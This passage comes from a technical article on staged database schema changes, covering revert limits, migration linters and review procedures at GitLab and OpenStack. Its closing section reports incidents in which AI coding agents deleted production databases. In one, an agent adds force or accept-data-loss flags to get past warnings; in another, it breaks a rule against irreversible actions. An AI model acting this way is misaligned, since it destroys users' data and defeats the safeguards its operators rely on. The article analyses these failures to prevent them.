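| Lengthen a text column from 10 to 50 characters | A value of 30 characters | May fail: the value doesn't fit the old column |
| Remove a rule against duplicates | Two rows with the same value | May fail: the old table forbids the second row |
| Drop a NOT NULL column that has no default | Any new row | Fails: nothing can fill the column |
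| Add a column | Values in that column | Succeeds, but the values disappear from the live table |
| Drop a foreign key | A row that breaks the old rule | Can succeed and leave a row that refers to nothing |

Vitess cannot determine in advance whether a revert will work. For the first three changes, a single write can make a revert fail that would have worked before it.

Suppose the `users` table were on PlanetScale and the team noticed the failing invoices at 12:20 on Tuesday. The team could still revert, but that option would expire by 12:31. Reverting would restore `name` for the users who had it, but the column would be null for the 280 people who signed up since noon. It would also be null for the 20,000 who signed up on Monday afternoon and overnight, because the revert would undo step 6 but not step 5. The team would still need the reverse backfill. Reverting would be possible because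 step 5 made `name` nullable. If the team had dropped the column while it was still NOT NULL, the first sign-up after the drop would have prevented a revert.

### What a two-way mapping has to remember

Database researchers have studied how to keep a migration reversible indefinitely. *Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) describes InVerDa, a system in which several versions of a schema exist side by side over one set of data. A developer describes each schema change in a small language called BiDEL, and InVerDa generates the views and triggers that carry reads and writes in both directions between versions. The tool pgroll, described earlier, does something similar for two versions, but its users write the conversions by hand.

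BiDEL requires the developer to supply any information needed to translate data in the reverse direction. A command that drops a column must include a function that computes the column's value, because programs using the new schema will insert rows without that value and programs using the old schema still expect it. In one example, a phone app shows only the most urgent tasks from a larger list, and its schema has no priority column. When someone adds a task in the app, InVerDa stores it with priority 1.

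The central requirement is a pair of round trips. Let *D*ₒ be any data that a program could store under the old schema and *D*ₙ any data it could store under the new one. Let *f* translate old to new and *g* translate new to old. Then:

> *g*(*f*(*D*ₒ)) = *D*ₒ and *f*(*g*(*D*ₙ)) = *D*ₙ

Herrmann and colleagues show that, for each kind of change in the language, both equations hold for the tables that users can see. They also show that the equations still hold after a write and across a chain of changes.

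The name split satisfies the left-hand equation but not the right-hand one, as Mary Ann Smith's name showed. Fixing this requires storing information that the old schema has no room for. InVerDa keeps it in auxiliary tables, which store as little as possible. For names, the table needs a row only for each user whose name the simple rule would split wrongly. A row recording that user 42's first name is 8 characters long is enough to split "Mary Ann Smith" correctly, and the millions of users with names like "Ada Lovelace" need no row.

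Herrmann and colleagues work through a harder case, in which one table becomes two and some rows belong in both. If a program edits one copy of such a row, the original table can hold only one version, so an auxiliary table keeps the other. If a program deletes one copy, another auxiliary table records the deletion. Without that record, the deleted copy would reappear the next time the system rebuilt the two tables from the original.

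The guarantee is only that data stored under one schema survives conversion to the other and back. A program using the other schema may not see all of that data, and its own writes may not be interpreted as the user meant them. For example, if an old program changes the name to "Mary Ann Jones Smith", the note about 8 characters may no longer be right.

InVerDa generates its code in under a second, and in the researchers' examples developers wrote up to 359 times less code than in SQL. But it is a prototype and leaves constraints to future work. Each further schema change between a program and the stored data also adds some delay to every query. *Evolution Language Framework for Persistent Objects* (2025) builds on the same approach. In production, teams mostly keep the information needed to reverse a migration more crudely, by leaving the old structure in place for a while.

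### Renaming or hiding before dropping

Nothing writes to `name` after step 5, so the team can keep the column for as long as it likes. Renaming it before the drop, as Barnett suggests, takes one command:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users RENAME COLUMN name TO name_unused;
```

In the example, the team would have renamed the column back at three o'clock, and the invoicing program would have worked again at once for nearly all users, but not for the 20,000 with a null. The change would have become irreversible when the team deleted `name_unused`, rather than at noon on Tuesday.

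Barnett also mentions a milder option in MySQL, which can make a column invisible. `SELECT *` then leaves the column out, but queries that name it still work. Hiding a column therefore causes fewer failures than renaming it, but it also uncovers fewer forgotten programs that still use it. PostgreSQL's `DROP COLUMN` only marks the column as dropped and leaves the old values on disk until something rewrites the rows, but PostgreSQL has no command to bring the column back.

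When someone runs DROP TABLE through Vitess' managed schema changes, Vitess delays the deletion by renaming the table, and a revert within the retention period renames it back with all its rows. After that, the table passes through the stages that Vitess' *Table lifecycle* calls hold, purge, evac and drop. Removing the table gradually also helps the server, because dropping a large table all at once can lock up MySQL. The data is still complete during the hold stage. Purging deletes the rows, so the data loss becomes irreversible when that stage begins, well before the table itself is dropped.

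## What do migration linters catch and miss?

Renaming a column before dropping it limits the damage if a program still needs the column. A migration linter can help engineers find such problems earlier by checking a migration before it runs and flagging operations that are likely to lock a table, fail or break a running program. Engineers usually run the linter on their own machines and again in the automated checks on each proposed code change.

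### Three ways to check a migration

Squawk, a linter for PostgreSQL, works from the SQL alone. It parses each statement into a tree that separates the command from the table and columns it affects, then checks the tree against a list of rules. This is more reliable than a plain text search. A search for "DROP COLUMN" would match a harmless comment but miss `ALTER TABLE users DROP name`, which also drops a column because COLUMN is optional.

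Strong Migrations works inside Rails instead. When a developer runs a migration, it intercepts calls such as `remove_column` and stops with an error if the operation is dangerous. Strong Migrations treats an operation as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds after acquiring its lock, or has a good chance of causing application errors. The error message includes instructions for making the change more safely.

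According to django-safe-migrations' *Comparison with Other Libraries*, django-strong-migrations inspects operations as the migration runs, while django-migration-linter analyses them beforehand and focuses on whether old code will work with the new schema. In the sample output in django-migration-linter's *django migration linter*, three of eight migrations fail, including one that drops a table and one that renames a table.

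Atlas replays migrations on a scratch database and inspects the resulting schema. This helps when a statement's danger depends on earlier migrations, as in the hypothetical shop that added "on_hold" to its order statuses (shown here with a shorter list):

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders MODIFY status
  ENUM('pending', 'paid', 'on_hold', 'shipped') NOT NULL;
```

The statement contains only the new list, so it doesn't show which value was added. Atlas gets the old list from the replay and can report that inserting a value before the end makes MySQL copy the table. In Mashraki's scenario, an AI model writes this migration because the specification asks for the statuses in the sequence an order goes through. The tests pass, and nothing in the one-line edit shows the reviewer that the copy will fill the disk.

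### Adding a unique constraint

Mashraki's other scenario is also an illustration from a company that sells a linter, not a report of a real incident. A company wants to stop people from opening two accounts with the same e-mail address. An AI model writes this migration, and it passes the tests on a development database with 40 users:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD CONSTRAINT unique_email UNIQUE (email);
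```

PostgreSQL enforces uniqueness with an index, which this command builds under an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. In production the build takes 90 seconds, during which every new query on `users` waits. Logins hang, the waiting requests use up the database connections, and services that never use the table start to fail.

All three linters flag this command. The safe version builds the index first:

```sql
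CREATE UNIQUE INDEX CONCURRENTLY unique_email ON users (email);
ALTER TABLE users ADD CONSTRAINT unique_email
  UNIQUE USING INDEX unique_email;
```

With `CONCURRENTLY`, programs can keep reading and writing during the build, but the command cannot run inside a transaction. If the table contains duplicates, the build fails and leaves an invalid index, which the team has to drop before trying again. The second command needs its lock only briefly because the index already exists.

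The rewrite shortens the lock, but old copies of the program may still mishandle the new uniqueness rule. In the scenario, the new version tells a visitor that the address is taken, while the old one returns a general server error. Once the index exists, PostgreSQL rejects duplicates from both versions, so the team should deploy the new one before building the index. Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* describes a set of checks, off by default, for changes that would make the database reject reads or writes from older versions of a program.

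### Making a column required

Once every program fills in `first_name`, the team may want the database to require it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ALTER COLUMN first_name SET NOT NULL;
```

Atlas' *Safe NOT NULL Migrations on PostgreSQL* describes two ways that adding a NOT NULL constraint to an existing column can go wrong. If any row has a null in that column, the command fails, which a test database may not reveal. If no row does, PostgreSQL still has to read the whole table to check, and it blocks all other reads and writes to the table while it does.

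Before version 18 of PostgreSQL, the safe version takes four commands:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD CONSTRAINT first_name_present
  CHECK (first_name IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE users VALIDATE CONSTRAINT first_name_present;
ALTER TABLE users ALTER COLUMN first_name SET NOT NULL;
ALTER TABLE users DROP CONSTRAINT first_name_present;
```

| Command | Lock | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add the check as NOT VALID | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, briefly | Applies the rule to new writes without reading existing rows |
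| Validate it | SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE | Reads every row while programs continue to read and write |
| Set NOT NULL | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, briefly | Skips the scan, because the valid check proves there are no nulls |
| Drop the check | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, briefly | Removes a rule that the column no longer needs |

Each command has to commit separately. Otherwise PostgreSQL holds the first command's lock during the validation, and the scan blocks the table just as the plain command does.

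The backfill has to finish before the first command runs, because NOT VALID exempts an existing row only until someone changes it. If Ada's first name were still null, she would get an error when she tried to change her e-mail address. If validation finds a null, it fails without undoing the first command, so the team can repair the row and validate again.

During validation, the temporary check works like a write-only constraint in F1. PostgreSQL 18 can add the NOT NULL constraint itself as NOT VALID, so two commands are enough. Neon recommends the same method for large tables and says the first command takes only milliseconds.

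Some tools can make the safer change themselves. Strong Migrations has a setting that does this for NOT NULL, foreign keys, check constraints and indexes. Atlas can generate the NOT NULL sequence, starting with a query that stops the deployment if the live column still contains nulls.

### Dropping a column

`ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN name` needs its lock only briefly. The danger comes from programs that still use the column, including Rails programs that merely have it in their cached list. Strong Migrations therefore stops every `remove_column` call and tells the developer to deploy this setting first:

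```ruby
class User < ApplicationRecord
  self.ignored_columns += ["name"]
end
```

When every copy of the program has the setting, the developer marks the removal as safe and runs it:

```ruby
class RemoveNameFromUsers < ActiveRecord::Migration[8.1]
  def change
    safety_assured { remove_column :users, :name, :text }
  end
end
```

After the migration, the developer deletes the `ignored_columns` line.

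Atlas treats data loss and the effect on programs as separate problems, because dropping even an empty column breaks a query that selects it. Atlas' *Lint* calls the order of releases "invisible in the SQL". On the day the team deploys the new setting, dropping the column would break old copies of the program. A week later the same statement may be safe, but the migration file and the linter's result are unchanged. The developer has to check whether the earlier release has reached every machine.

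All three rewrites are small expand-and-contract sequences, although for a dropped column the temporary addition is in the program:

| Goal | Expand | Migrate | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique values | Create a separate index | Fill it from existing rows | Attach it as a constraint, with nothing left to remove |
| No nulls | Add a temporary check | Validate existing rows | Set NOT NULL and drop the check |
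| Remove a column | Add a setting that ignores it | Deploy that setting everywhere | Drop the column and delete the setting |

### Table size, traffic and remaining readers

According to Strong Migrations' own guidance, small projects probably don't need the tool, because an operation that is unsafe on a large table can be safe on a small one with little traffic. A linter can't tell which kind of table is in production from the migration file or an empty scratch database. MigrationPilot, another PostgreSQL linter, scores each migration's risk out of 100, with up to 40 points for the lock, 30 for the table's size and 30 for how often programs query it. Without a connection to the production database, it has no data on table size or query frequency, which account for 60 of the points.

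A migration rewritten to be safe can still cause a lock queue if it has to wait behind a slow report. Strong Migrations calls a short lock timeout "extremely important" and can set one for every migration. CodeRabbit, an automated code-review service that runs Squawk, hides the rule that checks for missing timeouts because it considers the rule's findings low-signal. A developer who sees only CodeRabbit's comments may get no warning about a missing timeout.

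Most linters also check one migration at a time. But MigrationPilot can add up the estimated lock times in a whole directory. In its example, two files together lock an `orders` table for two minutes.

Monitoring company Honeycomb had an outage much like Mashraki's enum scenario. In June 2024 its engineers changed the values in a MySQL ENUM column, and MySQL unexpectedly rewrote the whole table. According to Honeycomb's *US Production site is down*, customers in the US region could not query their data for 20 minutes. The migration had passed tests and code review and run without trouble on smaller databases. Two earlier changes to the same column had caused no problems.

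Honeycomb's *Making Room for Some Lint* reports that the engineer on call tried Atlas on a similar change, one that removed a value from an ENUM. Atlas replayed the change on an empty database and found nothing wrong, although it already listed checks for ENUM changes. A linter can therefore miss a danger even when it has a rule for it. When the engineer added `ALGORITHM=INPLACE`, MySQL rejected the statement because it could not make the change in place. Honeycomb now uses a short script to check that every ALTER TABLE names an algorithm other than COPY.

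Engineers can measure that impact by rehearsing the migration on a full-size clone. Testing on a small table can mislead them. PostgresAI found that one AI reviewer approved a dangerous `SET NOT NULL` after it ran quickly in a test on a small table.

A clone of the database doesn't contain the programs that use it. *I scanned 1,066 Prisma migrations* describes MergeBrake, a tool that searches a project's code for remaining uses of a column. Searching for the column's name isn't enough, because Prisma lets the code call a column `fullName` while the database calls it `full_name`. MergeBrake matches the two names and lists the files that dropping the column would break. This could catch a forgotten page on the website, but probably not the invoicing program from the earlier example if another team keeps its code elsewhere. Mashraki acknowledges that Atlas can't determine from a migration whether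 anything still reads a column. That depends on live traffic and on which program versions are running.

### Warnings and overrides

The linter's settings determine whether a finding stops a migration. By default, Atlas fails a migration that would delete data, but only warns about broken programs, possible duplicates and blocking index builds. It would therefore let Mashraki's unique constraint through with two warnings. Mashraki recommends turning such warnings, and the one about ENUM values, into errors.

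The defaults also matter when a column is dropped. Suppose the team has a backup of `name` and adds `-- atlas:nolint destructive` above the DROP to accept the data loss. Atlas still warns that programs using the column will fail, but the check now passes.

Every linter described here can be overridden, since many flagged changes are intentional. Squawk accepts comments that turn off one rule for one statement, or all rules for a whole file. In Strong Migrations, developers normally wrap a column removal in a `safety_assured` block, so the block shows only that a developer considered the removal safe. Strong Migrations also can't inspect raw SQL. It stops the migration until the developer wraps the SQL in a `safety_assured` block, and then runs it unchecked.

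Atlas' *Verifying Migration Safety* describes a `force` setting that keeps a check active even when a developer tries to skip it. Atlas can also allow drops of columns whose names match a pattern, such as the prefix `drop_`, so a team that renames columns before deleting them can keep the check for all other columns.

Strong Migrations misses some risky changes even when nobody overrides its checks. It doesn't detect dangerous backfills, so it would accept a migration that adds `first_name` and fills ten million rows in the same transaction, locking the table throughout. It also doesn't check rollbacks by default, so reversing step 1 of the name split after people have started using the new columns would delete the data in those columns without a warning.

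### How often are linters right?

No independent study appears to have measured how many dangerous migrations linters catch, or how often engineers override them. The only detection rates available come from MigrationPilot's developer, who built the test set and compared three PostgreSQL linters on it:

| Linter | Dangerous migrations caught | Safe migrations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MigrationPilot | 30 of 33 | 1 of 17 |
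| pgfence | 25 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
| Squawk | 20 of 33 | 1 of 17 |

MigrationPilot's lead is weak evidence that it is the better tool, because its developer also wrote the test and probably thought of the same dangers for both. The test files and MigrationPilot's misses are public, so others can check the result. The comparison leaves out Atlas because its linter has required a paid account since version 0.38.

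MergeBrake's scan of three public projects produced 2,339 findings in 1,066 migrations, mostly foreign keys and indexes added in ways that block writes. The scan can't provide a detection rate because nobody checked which findings had caused problems. MergeBrake reports that many of the findings were safe in context.

Linters sometimes flag the rewrites they recommend. *Ignore unique constraint on drop constraint* (qoelet, 2021) fixed a rule in the linter Squawk that warned engineers when they replaced a primary key using an index built beforehand, the method Squawk recommended.

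Makers of linters disagree about how much such false alarms matter. CodeRabbit hides some rules to reduce them, while pgfence's *False Negatives* argues that a false alarm wastes five minutes but a missed danger causes an outage. pgfence can also run a migration on a real database and record the locks the migration takes, which can reveal errors in pgfence's rules. Before one release, its developers found that they had rated every lock discovered only this way as low risk, even ACCESS EXCLUSIVE.

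Honeycomb sees only a few harmful migrations a year, and its linter had not yet caught one when the company described it. When harmful migrations are this rare, even an accurate linter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 500 migrations a year, three of them dangerous, and Squawk performs as it did in MigrationPilot's test. It would catch about two of the three and flag about 29 safe ones. Checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take under two and a half hours a year, which is time worth spending to prevent two outages. But engineers would have to keep investigating every alarm even after finding that about 15 of every 16 were false.

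## How are the steps reviewed, and does the last one happen?

A linter can't detect whether an earlier release has reached every machine, so people have to check before they drop a column. GitLab and OpenStack build this check into their release procedures by putting each phase in a separate change, and people approve or run each change at a different time.

### GitLab's three releases for one column

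GitLab's engineers used to put the setting that makes Rails ignore a column and the migration that drops it into one merge request, GitLab's name for a proposed code change. In 2019, after an incident, GitLab's *Improve tooling and documentation to safely drop database columns* proposed spreading the work over three releases. GitLab now requires this sequence:

| Release | Change | GitLab's example |
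|---|---|---|
| M | Remove all code that uses the column, and ignore it | 12.5 |
| M+1 | Drop the column | 12.6 |
| M+2 | Delete the ignore setting | 12.7 |

With monthly releases, the sequence takes two months. The drop runs as a post-deployment migration, which starts only after the new version of the program has been deployed.

The releases have to be separate because many customers run their own copy of GitLab and install each release as a whole. A release that both ignored and dropped the column would break running copies of the previous one. Deleting the ignore setting too early can cause the same failure, because copies that started before the drop still have the column in their cached list. The setting therefore includes its own conditions. For the `name` column it would look like this:

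```ruby
ignore_column :name, remove_with: '12.7', remove_after: '2019-12-22'
```

Developers may delete this line only in release 12.7, and only after 22 December, the release date of 12.6. GitLab also spreads dropping a table and changing a column's default value over two releases each. When a table is dropped, each foreign key needs a separate migration.

### Who approves a step, and on what evidence?

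According to GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines*, two people approve each database change, first a database reviewer and then a database maintainer. They look at the output of an automated job that runs the migration and rolls it back. Another job runs the migration on a clone of the database and reports how long it took and how much the database's size changed. If the change adds or alters queries, the author has to supply the SQL and the database's plan for executing it, or the reviewer sends the request back.

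When a migration changes existing data, its author also states roughly how many records it modifies or deletes and what users would notice if it went wrong. If the migration can't be reversed, the author explains how the company could recover the data. Before a column is dropped, the reviewer checks that an earlier release ignored it.

GitLab also has an AI reviewer, which posts a single advisory note listing the problems it predicts would lead a maintainer to block the change. It can't run query plans on the clone, and the human reviewers still decide.

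GitLab's list of required items doesn't include a log of production queries showing that nothing reads the column. That may be enough where nearly every query comes from one program whose code the reviewers can search. It would not have saved the invoicing program in the `users` example. A team in that position could combine GitLab's requirements with the checks from earlier sections:

| Step | Evidence before approval |
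|---|---|
| 1. Add the columns | Output of the migration and its rollback, and the run time on a clone |
| 2. Write to both | The columns exist on every production database |
| 3. Copy the data | The last original copy of the program has stopped, and a trial batch on the clone changed the expected number of rows |
| 4. Switch reads | No rows still differ from the splitting rule, and queries on the new columns are fast enough |
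| 5. Stop writing `name` | The query log shows no readers over the whole waiting period |
| 6. Drop `name` | The final version runs on every machine, the log is still clear, and someone has restored a backup successfully |

The waiting period has to be longer than the gap between runs of the least frequent job. Barnett's wait of a few days would catch a page that visitors open every hour but could easily miss a monthly invoice run. A quarterly report needs a wait of more than three months. For a yearly report, asking the finance department is probably quicker than waiting.

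On a monthly release schedule, the whole name split takes about four months from first release to last, plus any extra wait for a quarterly report. The dual-write, new-read and final versions need three releases, the drop needs a fourth, and removing the ignore setting needs a fifth.

### What Keystone forbids in each phase

OpenStack's developers write migrations that other organizations run on their own machines. The developers can't choose when a column is dropped, so they sort the migrations in advance and let the operators decide when to run them.

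Keystone is the part of OpenStack that handles logins and permissions. Grasza, in *Rolling upgrades*, proposed banning drops and alterations there because they break upgrades in which several versions run side by side. Under the rules in OpenStack's *Database Migrations*, Keystone permits such changes, but only in a separate branch:

| | Expand branch | Contract branch |
|---|---|---|
| When operators run it | While old copies may still be running | After every copy runs the new release |
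| Allowed | New tables, columns, indexes and triggers; inserting data | Dropping or altering structure; changing or deleting data |
| Forbidden | Changing or deleting data; destructive schema changes | Additive schema changes |
| Triggers | Must keep data in sync between the two releases | Must go |

Each script belongs to one branch, so a developer has to split a migration that both adds and removes structure into two scripts. For the one-step `users` script, `ADD COLUMN` would go into the expand branch and `DROP COLUMN` into the contract branch.

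The UPDATE between them is harder to assign to a phase. Keystone's rules forbid modifying data in the expand phase, but also allow data migrations in the expand branch to fill new columns. The ban is presumably meant to protect data that the old release uses, and if so, filling `first_name` is fine. Keystone once had a third set of scripts for data migrations and later merged it into the expand branch, which may explain the inconsistency.

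Both releases must be able to read data written by either one. If triggers can't ensure this, Keystone's rules call for triggers that block the writes instead. The name split would be such a case once the new release showed two name boxes. Under a strict reading, the site would stay up, but nobody could change their name until the upgrade was over.

### Why two branches did not end Neutron's downtime

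In *Online Schema Migrations*, Bayer splits a real migration from Neutron, OpenStack's networking service, into two scripts. The original script created a table, copied rows into it and dropped the old columns. In Bayer's version, an expand script creates the table and a contract script drops the columns. A `depends_on` line can name the scripts that must run first, and Alembic, the migration tool, enforces that order.

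Neither of Bayer's two scripts copies the data, because he expected the program to move most of it while running. Alembic can therefore confirm that the new table exists, but not that it contains the old rows or that all old copies of Neutron have stopped. Bayer deferred the question of when contraction is safe.

Neutron adopted the two branches. OpenStack's *Database* describes the expand scripts as safe to apply while the server runs and the contract scripts as unsafe. But Neutron's new version couldn't work with the older schema, and its developers made no effort to avoid contract migrations. According to OpenStack's *[RFE] Upgrade controllers with no API downtime*, nearly every major upgrade still required operators to shut down all the Neutron servers. That request proposed moving slow data changes into the running program and making the contract migrations safe or eliminating them,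 but it ended with the status "Won't Fix".

The compatibility rule requires a new program to work with the expanded schema before anyone contracts it. Sorting the SQL doesn't make the program compatible with that schema.

### What does a reviewer of one piece see?

Adding two empty columns should be easier to review than a whole name split. The best experiment on splitting changes supports this only partly, and it was not about databases. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and students to review two changes to a small Java game. The changes came to about 100 lines in all, and the researchers had hidden three defects in them. Half the participants received both changes in one request, and half received them in two separate requests.

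| Result | Combined | Separate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time in seconds | 831 | 759 | 0.66 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and that result is tentative because the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Splitting also didn't help reviewers understand the purpose of the changes. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

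The conditions also favored splitting more than those in a migration do. The same person saw both pieces in one sitting, and neither piece depended on the other. At GitLab, a tool suggests a reviewer for each merge request, so a different person may well review each step, a month or more apart.

Suppose the `users` team works that way. In January, a reviewer approves two empty columns because they are harmless. In February, another approves a backfill because it runs in small batches. In May, a third approves the drop because April's release ignored the column. Each reviewer is right about the change they were shown, but none of them had to decide whether the site should split names at the first space, which is wrong for Anna Nagy. The January reviewer is in the best position to notice this problem but has the least to look at.

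GitLab lets authors ask for early feedback on the design when a change adds a table, alters the schema or introduces a new kind of query. This feedback is optional and doesn't replace the later reviews. In Agile Data's process, an engineer assesses which other systems use the structure before adding anything, to judge whether the whole change, including the last step, is feasible. If it would mean updating and redeploying twenty other applications, it probably isn't viable.

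### Links, scripts and removal dates

The simplest way to connect the steps is to link them. GitLab's merge request *Ignore columns* links to the issue that explains the work and to the separate request that removes the columns. That second request is marked closed, which on GitLab means it was never merged, so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn whether the columns are gone. Becker's change, which deletes ignore settings as the third step, links to the task under which the columns were dropped in release 16.8, so a reader can trace the removal back from there.

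Agile Data recommends writing the removal script at the same time as the addition. Engineers keep the removal script in a separate log of changes to run after the transition period. A reviewer can then see the addition and removal together, although a script that waits for years will need testing again. In Agile Data's example, engineers add a column in 2023 and give the old one a removal date in 2027.

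That date is a deadline for every program to move. GitLab's `remove_after` date, by contrast, is the earliest day on which deleting the ignore setting is safe. It keeps developers from deleting the setting too soon, but doesn't remind them to delete it later. GitLab's 2019 proposal included extending a command that lists obsolete settings so that it would check the dates, which at least gives somebody a list to work through.

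OpenStack's specification for Nova, its service for running virtual machines, required operators who used the new workflow to contract the schema by running `db contract` once for each formal release. This let developers reuse the names of old tables and columns.

### When the last step never happens

Removal is easy to postpone because nothing breaks when a team leaves an old column in place. The written policy for OpenStack's Nova also favors delay. *Add migration policy to upgrades devref* asks for almost all schema migrations to be additive, and tells developers to deprecate a column or table and keep it for compatibility before removing it. As a result, according to an article in Superuser, the OpenStack community's online magazine, if the new column arrives in the Kilo release, the old one can't be removed until Liberty "or later". OpenStack publishes a release about every six months.

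Lazy migration can delay the removal further, because some users may not log in for years, leaving their rows in the old format. OpenStack's *Database migrations* warns that such records can prevent developers from ever deleting the conversion code, and recommends a later migration that converts any remaining records and blocks the upgrade until it finishes.

There appears to be no published count of how often teams delay or skip contraction. The available studies show only that schemas grow much more than they shrink. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code in Database Applications* (2013), Qiu, Li and Su followed ten open-source programs, including the software behind Wikipedia, for between about three and ten years each. Their counts add up to 646 new tables and 173 dropped ones. Most of the new tables probably served new features, so the difference doesn't measure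 unfinished migrations. Vassiliadis, Zarras and Skoulis (2016) found that older tables are unlikely to be removed, and attributed this to how schema changes affect the surrounding code. This is consistent with teams avoiding contraction, but a table may also survive because people still need it.

The harm from stopping early depends on where the team stops. If it completes step 5 but never drops `name`, the column takes up perhaps 200 MB for ten million users, which hardly matters. But the column still looks usable, so a new employee writing a report could easily choose it over the two correct ones. After a year at 14 sign-ups a minute, `name` would be empty for more than seven million people and outdated for others.

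Stopping after step 4 is worse, because the dual writes become permanent. Every program that saves a name has to write three columns, even if its developers don't know about the migration. If a program writes only the new columns, its sign-ups fail while `name` is still NOT NULL, or leave `name` empty if it isn't. When a user asks the company to erase her name, someone has to remember to clear both the old and new columns. If a developer later creates a column with the same name as the old one, the ignore setting will make Rails ignore that column too.

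Such leftovers can add up over many years. *Database Design*, a project description from MIT's DSAIL research group, argues that teams add redundant data to avoid changing the schema, until the database or its programs are so degraded that the company has to rebuild the whole system. To study the trade-off, the group obtained six years of history from B2W, a large Brazilian online retailer. Its early analysis suggests that the best choice varies, and that teams should sometimes accept decay in the data to protect the program.

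### Does working in stages reduce failures?

No controlled comparison of staged and one-step migrations appears to exist. The best-known evidence on database changes comes from DORA's surveys of software workers, which began to cover the subject in 2018, according to dbsmasher's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2018). DORA found that teams that do well at continuous delivery, the ability to release changes safely at any time, keep their database changes as scripts in version control, discuss them with the people who run the production database, and let everyone see each change's progress. When teams do this, DORA reports, database changes don't slow them down or cause problems when they deploy code.

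DORA recommends parallel change as one of several techniques for avoiding downtime, along with tools such as gh-ost, but reports no separate effect for any of them. DORA's *Core Model* describes the programme's findings as "predictive relationships". A team's habits help predict its results, but a team that handles migrations carefully may have few failures for other reasons, such as experienced engineers and thorough tests. DORA suggests a useful measure, the percentage of failed changes in which a database change played a part. A company could track it before and after adopting expand and contract, although anything else the company changed in those months would also affect the figure.

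Qiu and colleagues checked 146 schema revisions by hand to measure how closely schema and code are tied. In about half, the same commit also contained code changes that the new schema required, and another 22 percent needed no code changes. In the rest, developers had changed the related code at another time or the commit contained only unrelated code. The mean number of changed lines of code per revision ranged from 89 to 1,352 across projects, but the medians were only 5 to 27, so a few very large commits account for most of the mean.

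These figures support the premise of staged migration, that old code often doesn't work with a new schema. They don't show whether staged migration succeeds, because Qiu and colleagues counted commits, not deployments or outages. Two changes in one commit may still reach the servers at different times, and most of the ten projects were web programs that other people installed.

GitLab moved to three releases after the 2019 incident, but incidents continued. In July 2021 it had a rise in server errors, which GitLab's *2021-07-15* (2021) traces to an outdated list of columns in memory. The review proposed a test environment that runs old and new versions together. After another incident, GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* expanded the explanation of why engineers must ignore a column before dropping it. These incidents don't show whether the failure rate fell, because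 there is no count of successful column removals.

Keeping an old column clearly prevents errors in programs that still query it. The net effect of a staged migration is uncertain, though, because it also adds backfills, dual writes and months in a mixed state, any of which can fail in ways that a one-step change during an hour of planned downtime would not.

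## What goes wrong when AI agents change databases?

Staged migration protects a database only if whoever runs the steps follows them. Increasingly, the steps are run by an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as running commands against a database. An agent with a production password can write and run a migration, but it can also do anything else the password allows. In the four best-known cases since July 2025, an agent destroyed a production database during work that didn't require deleting anything.

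### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent wiped the production database. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) opens with this case. According to Bytebase, which sells database access controls, Lemkin lost about 100 hours but no revenue, because the app wasn't yet in commercial use. Lemkin thought the same accident a few weeks later might have been much worse.

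The agent evidently kept its access during the freeze, which was only a rule for it to follow. A six-step migration plan is also only a rule, so it would have been no stronger unless the system blocked commands outside the plan. A read-only production login during the freeze would have prevented the deletion. A linter would have helped only if the agent had to send its commands through it, and a backup could only have shortened the repair.

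### One schema change and 87 tables

In another case that Madden describes, a developer asked an agent to change one field in a schema, and the agent dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env file`, which holds settings such as the database's address and password, pointed at the production database. The tool didn't check which database it was about to change.

Some tools can make a database match the schema in the project's code with one command, deleting whatever doesn't fit. They are meant for development, and they stop with a warning if data would be lost. If nobody is at the keyboard to answer, they fail with an error that lists the option for skipping the warning, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. According to Madden, an agent tries to get the command to finish without an error, so it adds the option and runs the command again.

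Staged steps could have helped here, because adding a field belongs to the expand phase, which drops nothing. A program that enforced the phases would have blocked the first of the 87 drops. A linter probably wouldn't have caught them, because a command of this kind can alter the database without producing a migration file for the linter to check. The simplest remedy would have been a `.env` file with the address of a development database, so that the same mistake destroyed only test data.

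### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, used an AI agent that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

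besthub.dev's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that Railway, the company hosting the database, let programs delete a volume without any confirmation. In its later explanation, the agent described having guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the environment for tests. According to Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, the backups were on the same volume.

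The accounts differ on how much data was lost. besthub.dev reports that the only backup was three months old and that staff were rebuilding orders from payment records and calendars. Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days later, and Clauday says Railway restored it from its own backups with 46 minutes of data missing. besthub.dev's account was probably written before the recovery. Both besthub.dev and Clauday are minor sites, so the technical details are less certain than the outline of events.

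This incident involved no migration to split into steps and no SQL for a linter to check. An access token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent. PocketOS had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. Jer Crane, the founder, said that when he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

### A production database used as scratch space, July 2026

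To plan a migration, Prisma 7 and earlier versions replay a project's migration files in a disposable "shadow" database and examine the resulting schema. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run, without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, and on those hosts the developer has to supply a database's address.

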